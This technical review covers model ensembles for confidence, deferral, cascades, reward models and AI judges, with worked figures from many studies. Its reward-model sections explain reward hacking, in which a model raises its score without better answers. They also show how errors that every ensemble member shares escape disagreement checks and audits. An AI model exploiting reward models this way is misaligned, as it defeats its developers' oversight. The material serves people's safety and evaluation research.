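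Studies of language models also support using both parts. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) measured one model's uncertainty from repeated samples and added its disagreement with other models. The sum had a lower AURC than either part in every test. It cut AURC by over 20% and raised accuracy at 90% coverage by over 1.5 points on HotpotQA (questions that need several facts) and XSum (news summaries).

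In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026), a second model processes the first model's answer, and the signal is how improbable the text is under the second model. On average across 15 pairs of models, this signal identified correct answers better than the first model's own entropy on general-knowledge questions and school mathematics. Only the cross-model method uses a second model, so part of the gain may come from that model being more capable.

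In practice, the split is therefore mostly useful for deciding what to do with a deferred case. For choosing which cases to defer, averaged confidence is a better starting point than disagreement alone. Adding a disagreement signal is justified only if it improves on averaged confidence, and Abe and colleagues' results with image ensembles suggest it may not.

### Does an ensemble select better than one model?

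Rabanser and Papernot compared single networks, temperature-scaled networks and ensembles of five networks on three sets of photographs. The ensembles came closest to the perfect ranking. The researchers got the same result with five fine-tuned copies of Google's Gemma 3 4B, a small language model. A larger model also helped. On MMLU, the area between the risk-coverage curve and the perfect one was 0.107 for Gemma's 4-billion-parameter version and 0.082 for the 12-billion-parameter version.

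The improvement was small on the ultrasound images. The ensemble's AURC was 0.0310, compared with 0.0324 for its members on average, and the difference in review rates was within the noise. But the ensemble's output was "no biopsy" for fewer malignant images, 0.14% compared with 0.26%. The five networks shared the same design, starting weights and training images, and their outputs barely differed on most images, so averaging had little effect.

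In the same study, calibrating each network's logits before averaging cut the ensemble's ECE from 2.9% to 1.4% without a clear change in AURC, as expected. It also lowered the review rate by 2.2 points, because the policy uses probability thresholds as well as a ranking.

### Cascades

A cascade runs a cheap model first and passes only the harder cases to costlier ones. Wang, Kondratyuk and colleagues (2020), in *Wisdom of Committees*, showed that this could make an ensemble cheaper than a single large network. Their image classifiers worked as follows:

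1. Run the first network and compute its confidence.
2. If the confidence reaches the threshold for that stage, stop.
3. Otherwise run the next network and average its logits with those already computed.
4. Compare the new confidence with the next threshold, and continue until one is met or no networks remain.

Wang and colleagues chose the thresholds by trying many combinations on held-out images and keeping the one with the best trade-off between accuracy and computation. This method doesn't require calibrated confidence, because it selects thresholds by their results. It also gives each stage its own threshold, which matters because each stage averages a different number of networks. Their networks were often slightly underconfident, so thresholds set directly from costs would have sent too many images to the next stage.

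One cascade of four networks matched the accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, then a leading image classifier, with 5.4 times less computation on average. The first network alone handled 67.3% of the images, and only 5.5% needed all four. However, an image that goes through every stage can require more computation than the single large network. Wang and colleagues were able to limit this worst case with little loss of efficiency by choosing smaller networks.

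Written answers rarely match word for word, so a cascade of language models needs a measure of agreement other than exact matching. Soiffer and colleagues ran three small models and scored each answer by its average similarity in wording or meaning to the other two. They returned the highest-scoring answer if its score passed a threshold, and otherwise ran Llama 3.1 70B. The table compares the results at 40% of the large model's computation. "Token confidence" in the table means using a small model's own token probabilities to decide when to defer.

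| Task | Agreement | Token confidence | Large model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage (accuracy) | 84.3% | 82.3% | 82.7% |
| News summaries (overlap score) | 0.261 | 0.259 | 0.267 |
| French to English (quality score) | 0.747 | 0.744 | 0.747 |
| TriviaQA, facts from memory (accuracy) | 75.0% | 77.6% | 80.7% |

Agreement did better than token confidence on the first three tasks, although the margins for summaries and translation are tiny. Token confidence did better on TriviaQA. One small model may have learned a fact that the others haven't, and using agreement then means deferring to the large model when a small model was already right, or favouring a wrong answer.

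Sending more cases up the cascade doesn't always make it more accurate. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested cascades that look for false or unsupported statements in AI-written text. On three types of error, the best cascades scored 0.6 to 2.6 points above OpenAI's GPT-6-sol in balanced accuracy at 1.2% to 3.3% of its cost, though the smallest lead was within the noise. Accuracy on these types peaked when the first model passed on 20% to 30% of cases and fell when it passed on more. The threshold formula suggests this is because, once the first model has passed on the hard cases, the next model may be wrong more often than the first on those that remain.

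On another type of error, the best cascade trailed GPT-6-sol by 7.1 points. Majority voting was less reliable than the cascades. It beat the best single model on two types of error and did worse on three.

### When every model agrees

The simplest agreement rule accepts an answer only if every model gives it. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) tested this rule with four models from different developers: Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5. The counts below are calculated from the paper's percentages.

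| Test | Questions | Unanimous | Wrong among these | Accuracy when unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, competition mathematics | 500 | 425 (85%) | 2 | 99.5% |
| GPQA, graduate science | 198 | 26 (13%) | 6 | 76.9% |
| MMLU-Pro, broad knowledge | 1,000 | 480 (48%) | 143 | 70.2% |

Accepting every unanimous answer works almost perfectly for mathematics but would be dangerous on MMLU-Pro, where three in ten unanimous answers were wrong. Wrong answers to a mathematics problem can be almost any number, so models that make different mistakes seldom agree, whereas multiple-choice questions offer only a few wrong answers, which makes agreement on one more likely. But the panel's overall accuracy was just 37% on GPQA and 46% on MMLU-Pro, which is surprisingly low for models of this strength, so faulty grading or prompting may account for some of the apparent errors.

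Liu derives a formula for how often all M models give the same wrong answer:

sᴹ × Πⱼ ((1 − a)k + j) / (k + j), for j = 0 to M − 1, with k = 1/ρ − 1

Here a is the models' average accuracy, ρ is the correlation between their errors, and s is the chance that a model that is wrong gives the most tempting wrong answer. On a yes-or-no question there is only one wrong answer, so s is 1. For four models that are each right 80% of the time, the formula and its counterpart for right answers give:

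| Error correlation | Unanimous | Wrong among these |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41% | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 71% | 9.9% |

Correlated errors make unanimity more common and less reliable. Out of 1,000 questions, the correlated panel would make about 70 unreviewed errors, compared with about two for the independent panel. An operator who tracks only coverage might still think the correlated panel is better because it handles more cases.

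Across seven tests, the formula predicted the share of unanimous errors to within 0.9 points on average. Liu calls it parameter-free because nothing in it is fitted to the result, but measuring a, ρ and s still requires questions with known answers. Operators who have such questions can also use them to measure the unanimous error rate directly.

### When the data change

Under distribution shift, deferral can fail in two ways. The system may send far more cases to review, or the cases it accepts may get worse. Sadib and colleagues saw both when they applied an ensemble and thresholds developed on one set of ultrasound images, unchanged, to 614 images from another:

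| | Original data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| Images sent to review | 31.1% | 63.0% |
| Biopsy recommendations that were for malignant lumps | 95.1% | 62.4% |
| ECE | 1.4% | 19.0% |

Disagreement rose on the new images. A stricter version of the policy, designed to let about half the images past its disagreement check, let through only 20.5% of the new ones. But predictions for the accepted images were still much less reliable than before. None of the five policies tested, strict or lenient, got more than 77.3% of its biopsy recommendations right.

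Part of this fall came from the mix of images rather than the networks. Only 38% of the new images were malignant, compared with 71% of the originals, and a lower base rate means more false alarms for each correct one. If the policy had recommended biopsies for malignant and benign images at the same rates as before, about 83% of its recommendations would still have been for malignant lumps. The rest of the fall, to 62.4%, came from worse predictions: the share of benign images with a biopsy recommendation rose from 10% to 22%.

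Rabanser and Papernot found a similar decline with corrupted photographs and with tissue slides from a different hospital. As the shift grew, the risk-coverage curve moved further from the perfect curve, so a stricter threshold gave less protection against errors.

Ensembles can be good at deferring when the input is clearly unusable. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) used ordinary prompts to set thresholds for when language models should answer, then corrupted the passages that the questions referred to. On CoQA, a set of conversational questions, a rule based on an ensemble of fine-tuned adapters answered only 3.6% to 7.6% of the corrupted prompts. A rule based on how much one model's repeated answers varied in meaning still answered most of them. The comparison isn't quite even, because no threshold could make the single-model rule as selective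 as the ensemble rule on ordinary prompts. On TriviaQA with its passages, however, the ensemble rule answered almost nothing even when the prompts were intact.

Deferral rules based on the average prediction or on disagreement can't catch a mistake that all the members make with confidence. Suppose five networks trained on one hospital's scans learn to associate a particular scanner's mark with healthy patients. At a second hospital, where the mark appears on every scan, all five may give "healthy" a probability of 0.97 for a patient who is ill. Their average is 0.97 and their disagreement is zero, the same as for a healthy patient, so neither a threshold on the average nor a disagreement check will send the scan to a doctor.

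An operator can detect such errors only with information from outside the ensemble, for example by having people check a random sample of the accepted answers. In the earlier example, the operator added the logits of a shared signal, expected 59 errors and got 200. Checking 100 random cases would reveal about 20 errors instead of the expected six.

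## Ensembles of reward models and AI judges

A language model in training produces far more text than people could read, so developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, and use its scores to steer the training. Language models also serve as AI judges, which grade an answer, pick the better of two, or decide whether another model has completed a task. People never check most of these scores, so developers want a sign that a score is unreliable. In an ensemble, low confidence in the averaged verdict or a wide spread among the members' scores may be such a sign.

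### Rewards as logits

Most reward models learn from pairs of answers, using the formula

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

If a reward model gives response A a reward of 3 and response B a reward of 1, it predicts that a person will prefer A 88% of the time. The difference between the two rewards is the logit of that probability, so averaging rewards is a form of logit averaging. One member that gives a very high score can therefore dominate the mean.

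A reward model's predicted preference between two answers to the same prompt depends only on the difference between their scores. One model may therefore score the answers to a question around 0 and another around 10, yet both predict the same preferences. These offsets don't change how the mean ranks the answers, but an ensemble that takes the minimum would always use the first model's score. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) fixed this by adding a term to the training loss that pushes the two rewards in each pair to sum to about zero.

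### Mean, worst case and variance penalty

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining the scores. One takes the mean, another takes the lowest score, and the third subtracts a multiple λ of the members' variance from the mean. Suppose five reward models score three answers to one question, and λ is 0.1:

| Answer | True quality | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Variance-penalised |
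|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, sound | 2 | 2.2, 2.1, 2.0, 1.9, 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| B, overrated by one model | 1 | 9, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2.6 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| C, overrated by all | 0 | 4.2, 4.1, 4.0, 3.9, 3.8 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 4.0 |

The mean ranks B above A because of a single faulty score, while the other two rules rank A above B. All three rules rank C first. C's scores are close together, so neither the lowest score nor the variance gives any warning.

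Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, showed that the three rules are versions of one formula:

combined reward = −β ln( (1/k) Σᵢ exp(−rᵢ/β) )

A very large β gives the mean, and as β approaches zero the result approaches the lowest score. In between, the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β) approximates the full formula, and the two match exactly when the rewards follow a normal distribution. For answer B, both give 2.50 at λ = 0.01. At λ = 0.5 the full formula gives 1.22, but the variance penalty gives −2.52, although no model scored the answer below 1, because one very high score increases the variance. The variance is also hard to estimate from a few models, with a typical relative error of about 71% for five.

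### The founding experiments

Reward hacking, or overoptimisation, happens when a language model learns to raise its reward without giving better answers. Coste and colleagues studied it with a 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of people. The gold model labelled the training pairs for much smaller reward models and later measured the true quality of the answers. In some runs, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators.

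The best-of-n experiments generated up to 12,500 answers and kept the one with the highest score. With clean labels, ensembles of five reward models improved the final gold score by up to about 30% over single models, and with noisy labels by up to about 75%. Averaging the scores still led to overoptimisation with noisy labels, while the worst-case and variance-penalised rules did not. In reinforcement learning, those two rules prevented overoptimisation only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the original model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

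With noisy labels, the variance of the members' scores also increased during training, by about 2.5 times when the language model trained on the mean but by only about 20% under the variance penalty. Training on the mean evidently moved the model towards answers that some members overrated.

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data for two of their three tasks and reached a less favourable conclusion. At each of three sizes, they pre-trained five networks that differed only in their random seeds, then fine-tuned each network five times per task. The 25 reward models for each task and size had nearly the same accuracy on held-out data. But when two models from different pre-training runs each chose the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time on summaries and assistant dialogue.

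Ensembles whose members came from different pre-training runs worked best. On summaries, best-of-n selection beat the original model's output 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and 90% with one whose members differed in pre-training. A larger reward model judged which output was better. Averaging the members' scores usually worked as well, or nearly as well, as any other way of combining them, and using the lowest score generally did worse.

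All the ensembles remained vulnerable to errors that their members shared. After training for helpfulness, about half of the assistant's answers contained lists, compared with about 8% of the answers people had preferred in the training data. Summaries doubled in length after training for quality, and became shorter and left out numbers after training for factual accuracy. The members all gave these changes higher scores, as with answer C. Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it. Their results may differ from those of Coste and colleagues partly because human preference data can contain a slight bias toward longer text, which every reward model learns and training then exaggerates.

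Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, averaged the weights of several reward models instead of their scores. They fine-tuned the reward models from one pre-trained network, varying the data order, training settings and starting checkpoint. Averaging more models delayed the point at which quality began to fall during reinforcement learning. The resulting language model beat one trained with a single reward model 79.4% of the time on their measure of preference. They also argue that averaging weights, unlike averaging scores, reduces the memorisation of wrong labels, because each run memorises them differently.

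Like any model soup, a weight-averaged reward model gives a single score, with no spread between members, so a developer can't apply a variance penalty to it. Its members must also share their pre-training, which rules out the more varied ensembles that worked best for Eisenstein and colleagues.

### Why agreement can hide an error

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, worked out how shared errors affect both the mean score and the warning that disagreement provides. Suppose each of J members has errors with variance σ², and every pair of errors has correlation ρ. If the members also have the same average error on a given prompt, then

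variance of the mean's error = σ² × (1 + (J − 1)ρ) / J

expected disagreement = σ² × (J − 1)(1 − ρ) / J

The two always add up to σ². As the errors become more alike, the mean becomes less reliable and the members disagree less. For five members with σ² = 1:

| Error correlation | Variance of the mean's error | Disagreement | Limit on overstatement, best of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.29 |
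| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 2.23 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 2.77 |

The last column gives an upper limit on how far the chosen answer's mean score exceeds its true quality, on average. The limit is √(2v ln K), where v is the variance in the second column and K is the number of answers. This limit holds if large errors are no more common than in a normal distribution and the average error on the prompt is zero.

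Afrin and Shihab also proved that no analysis of the members' scores alone can reveal a shared error. If every reward model adds one point to answers with lists, the scores are the same as they would be if lists made answers one point better. Telling the two cases apart requires outside evidence, such as human ratings or a test that the answer must pass.

They then used five reward models to choose among 32 answers to school mathematics questions, all written by a very small language model. Choosing by their mean score gave a right answer for 10.0% of the test questions, compared with 7.5% for the best single member and 10.8% for both the worst-case and variance-penalised rules. None of the differences from the mean was statistically clear. Using all five members instead of one raised the share of right answers by an average of 2.8 points and reduced overstatement. The language model's own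 accuracy was only 3%, so stronger models could give different results.

Other recent work extends the earlier rules without removing this limit. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) adapts the worst-case rule to a training method that has no separate reward model. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) lowers rewards when human annotators disagree as well as when ensemble members do. That can help with ambiguous cases, but it would not catch a bias that the annotators and models share. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves how fast the mean of several reward models converges if they are independent draws from one training process, but averaging more models can't cancel an error that the process gives to all of them.

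### Agents that estimate their own success

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, can predict their own success on 100 software tasks. For each of three models, one agent wrote a patch, and separate agents running on the same model estimated the chance that it would work, either before the attempt or after seeing the patch. The GPT agents succeeded on 35% of the tasks, but their average estimate after seeing the patch was 73%. The corresponding figures were 22% and 77% for Gemini, and 27% and 61% for Claude.

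| Estimate | ECE, GPT-5.2-Codex | ECE, Gemini 3 Pro | ECE, Claude Opus 4.5 | AUROC, GPT | AUROC, Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attempt | 0.35 | 0.77 | 0.38 | 62% | 64% |
| After the patch | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.37 | 58% | 55% |
| Average of the two | 0.37 | 0.66 | 0.36 | 62% | 57% |
| Lower of the two | 0.32 | 0.65 | 0.31 | 57% | 54% |
| Higher of the two | 0.44 | 0.78 | 0.46 | 68% | 65% |
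| After the patch, told to look for bugs | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 55% | 64% |

Taking the lower estimate cut ECE from 0.42 to 0.32 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.31 for Claude, measured against the estimate after the patch. Plain averaging gave 0.37 and 0.36. The reason is simple arithmetic. Averaging two estimates of the same event can't change their overall mean, so the average keeps the mean overconfidence of the two. For the minimum,

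min(a, b) = (a + b)/2 − |a − b|/2

so it lowers the average by half the gap between the estimates. For GPT, this removed 8 of the average's 37 points of overconfidence. The size of the correction depends on how far the two estimates differ, which has no necessary connection with how overconfident they are.

Calibrated estimates match the true success rate on average, so the minimum of two different ones must be too low on average. Take the two forecasters with independent signals that are each right 80% of the time, and suppose they predict whether patches will work when half of them do. Each gives a patch either 0.8 or 0.2:

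| Lower estimate | Share of patches | Patches that work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 34% | 94% |
| 0.2 | 66% | 27% |

The minimum predicts a success rate of 40% instead of 50%. Its estimates are too low in both rows, and the second row combines patches that both forecasters doubt with patches on which they disagree. Adding more estimators makes the underestimate worse, because a new estimate, even one that contains no new information, can lower the minimum but never raise it.

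Taking the lower estimate did not improve the ranking of tasks, even for the overconfident agents. The higher estimate separated successes from failures better for GPT and Claude, although these differences are uncertain with only 100 tasks. All the combinations also had worse Brier scores than a constant forecast equal to each agent's success rate. For GPT, the constant forecast would score 0.23, compared with 0.32 for the lower estimate.

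Someone with past results can correct overconfidence directly by rescaling the estimates. Platt scaling cut the ECE of GPT's post-patch estimates to 0.01. But those estimates barely separate success from failure, so after rescaling most of them will be close to the 35% success rate. Telling the agent to look for bugs gave a lower ECE than taking the minimum for all three models. For Claude and Gemini, it also seemed to lower confidence more on failed patches than on successful ones, but these differences were not statistically significant.

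### How well calibrated are AI graders?

Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, had seven language models grade students' answers in chemistry, general science and electronics. The average ECE was 0.166 for the models' stated confidence, 0.235 for token probabilities and 0.229 for the share of five repeated samples that gave the majority verdict.

All five samples agreed 89.5% of the time, so mean confidence from the vote was about 97%, while the graders were right about 74% of the time.

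These differences affect how much grading a school could automate. If a school allowed at most 10% wrong grades, the larger models could use their stated confidence to grade an average of 31% of the general science answers, 17% of the electronics answers and 4% of the chemistry answers. Using the vote share, they could grade less than 1% of each.

Repeated scoring can still make a judge more accurate by averaging out random variation. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026), accuracy rose from 71.7% with one score to 77.3% with two and 81.5% with eight. A smaller judge's accuracy rose from 64.8% to 79.2%. These figures measure only accuracy, and most of the improvement came from the first few scores.

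### Panels of different judges

A panel of different models should make fewer identical mistakes than one model sampled repeatedly, but its members still share many errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.391 among nine judges. For k judges with average error correlation ρ, the equivalent number of independent votes is k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ), which is 2.18 for this panel. The same formula gives the sharpening factor for correlated forecasts. All nine judges were right on 290 of the 1,000 items, and all nine were wrong on 51. With independent errors, we would expect all nine to be wrong on fewer than one item.

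Related judges can still add some information if the combination is calibrated. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) compared a panel of 38 judges from nine model families with a panel of the best judge from each family. After calibration, the full panel had a log loss of 0.0157 and the smaller one 0.0185. The improvement is statistically clear but tiny, equivalent to raising the typical probability assigned to the right verdict from 98.2% to 98.4%.

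*A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026) points out that adding judges also makes calibration harder when human labels are scarce. Three judges that answer yes or no can produce eight patterns of votes, while nine can produce 512, so 500 labelled cases are too few to estimate a separate success rate for every pattern of nine votes. Combining the votes with one weight per judge needs far fewer labels, but it can't capture every way the judges' errors depend on one another.

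Some evidence supports choosing judges from different developers. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), models from four families compared pairs of answers. Judges favoured answers from their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points, after accounting for answer quality. A mixed panel can partly cancel this favouritism. In the study, changing the mix of judges changed 18.5% of outcomes relative to a balanced panel, and 55.4% of verdicts reversed when the two answers swapped places.

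*AURA-Eval* (2026) compared all ten possible three-judge panels from a pool of five judges. The two most accurate panels combined models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while panels with two judges from one developer ranked lower. But one of those lower-ranked panels included the older GPT-4o, so the difference may reflect the quality of the judges. With only 243 test cases and an accuracy of about 75%, chance alone can shift a result by about three percentage points.

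*GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German law essays, takes the median score of three AI judges from different developers, so one unusually severe or lenient judge has little influence. It cites an earlier test in which pooling three models raised agreement with expert examiners by up to 0.15 compared with the best of the three alone, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Neither the benchmark nor the earlier test separates the effect of using judges from different developers from the effect of using more judges.

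Mixed panels are therefore plausibly more accurate and fairer, but none of these comparisons tests whether they are better calibrated than equally capable panels from one developer. Afrin and Shihab's experiments can't show this either, because both of their two-judge panels used models from one family. The clearest evidence that variety helps comes from the reward models with different pre-training seeds, but those models also shared errors.

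### Rare and costly failures

These studies don't show how often an ensemble would miss a rare but very harmful failure, such as a dangerous change hidden in otherwise good code, because their tests are too small. If such a failure occurs once in 10,000 cases, a test of 1,000 cases has a 90% chance of containing none. Missing it would also barely change ECE, because changing one verdict in 10,000 from right to wrong moves ECE by at most 0.0001.

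Formal guarantees also need a lot of data. Afrin and Shihab derived a limit on how far selection can exploit a panel's errors, but with 80 pairs of checked answers the limit was too loose to be informative. They estimate that a useful limit would need about 100,000 pairs.

Selection can also make a rare error common. Suppose one answer in 1,000 has a flaw that makes every reward model give it the top score. An auditor who reads 100 random answers will probably see none. Best-of-64 selection will return a flawed answer for about 6% of prompts, and best-of-1,000 for about 63%. To find this kind of failure, auditors therefore have to sample the answers that selection returns.
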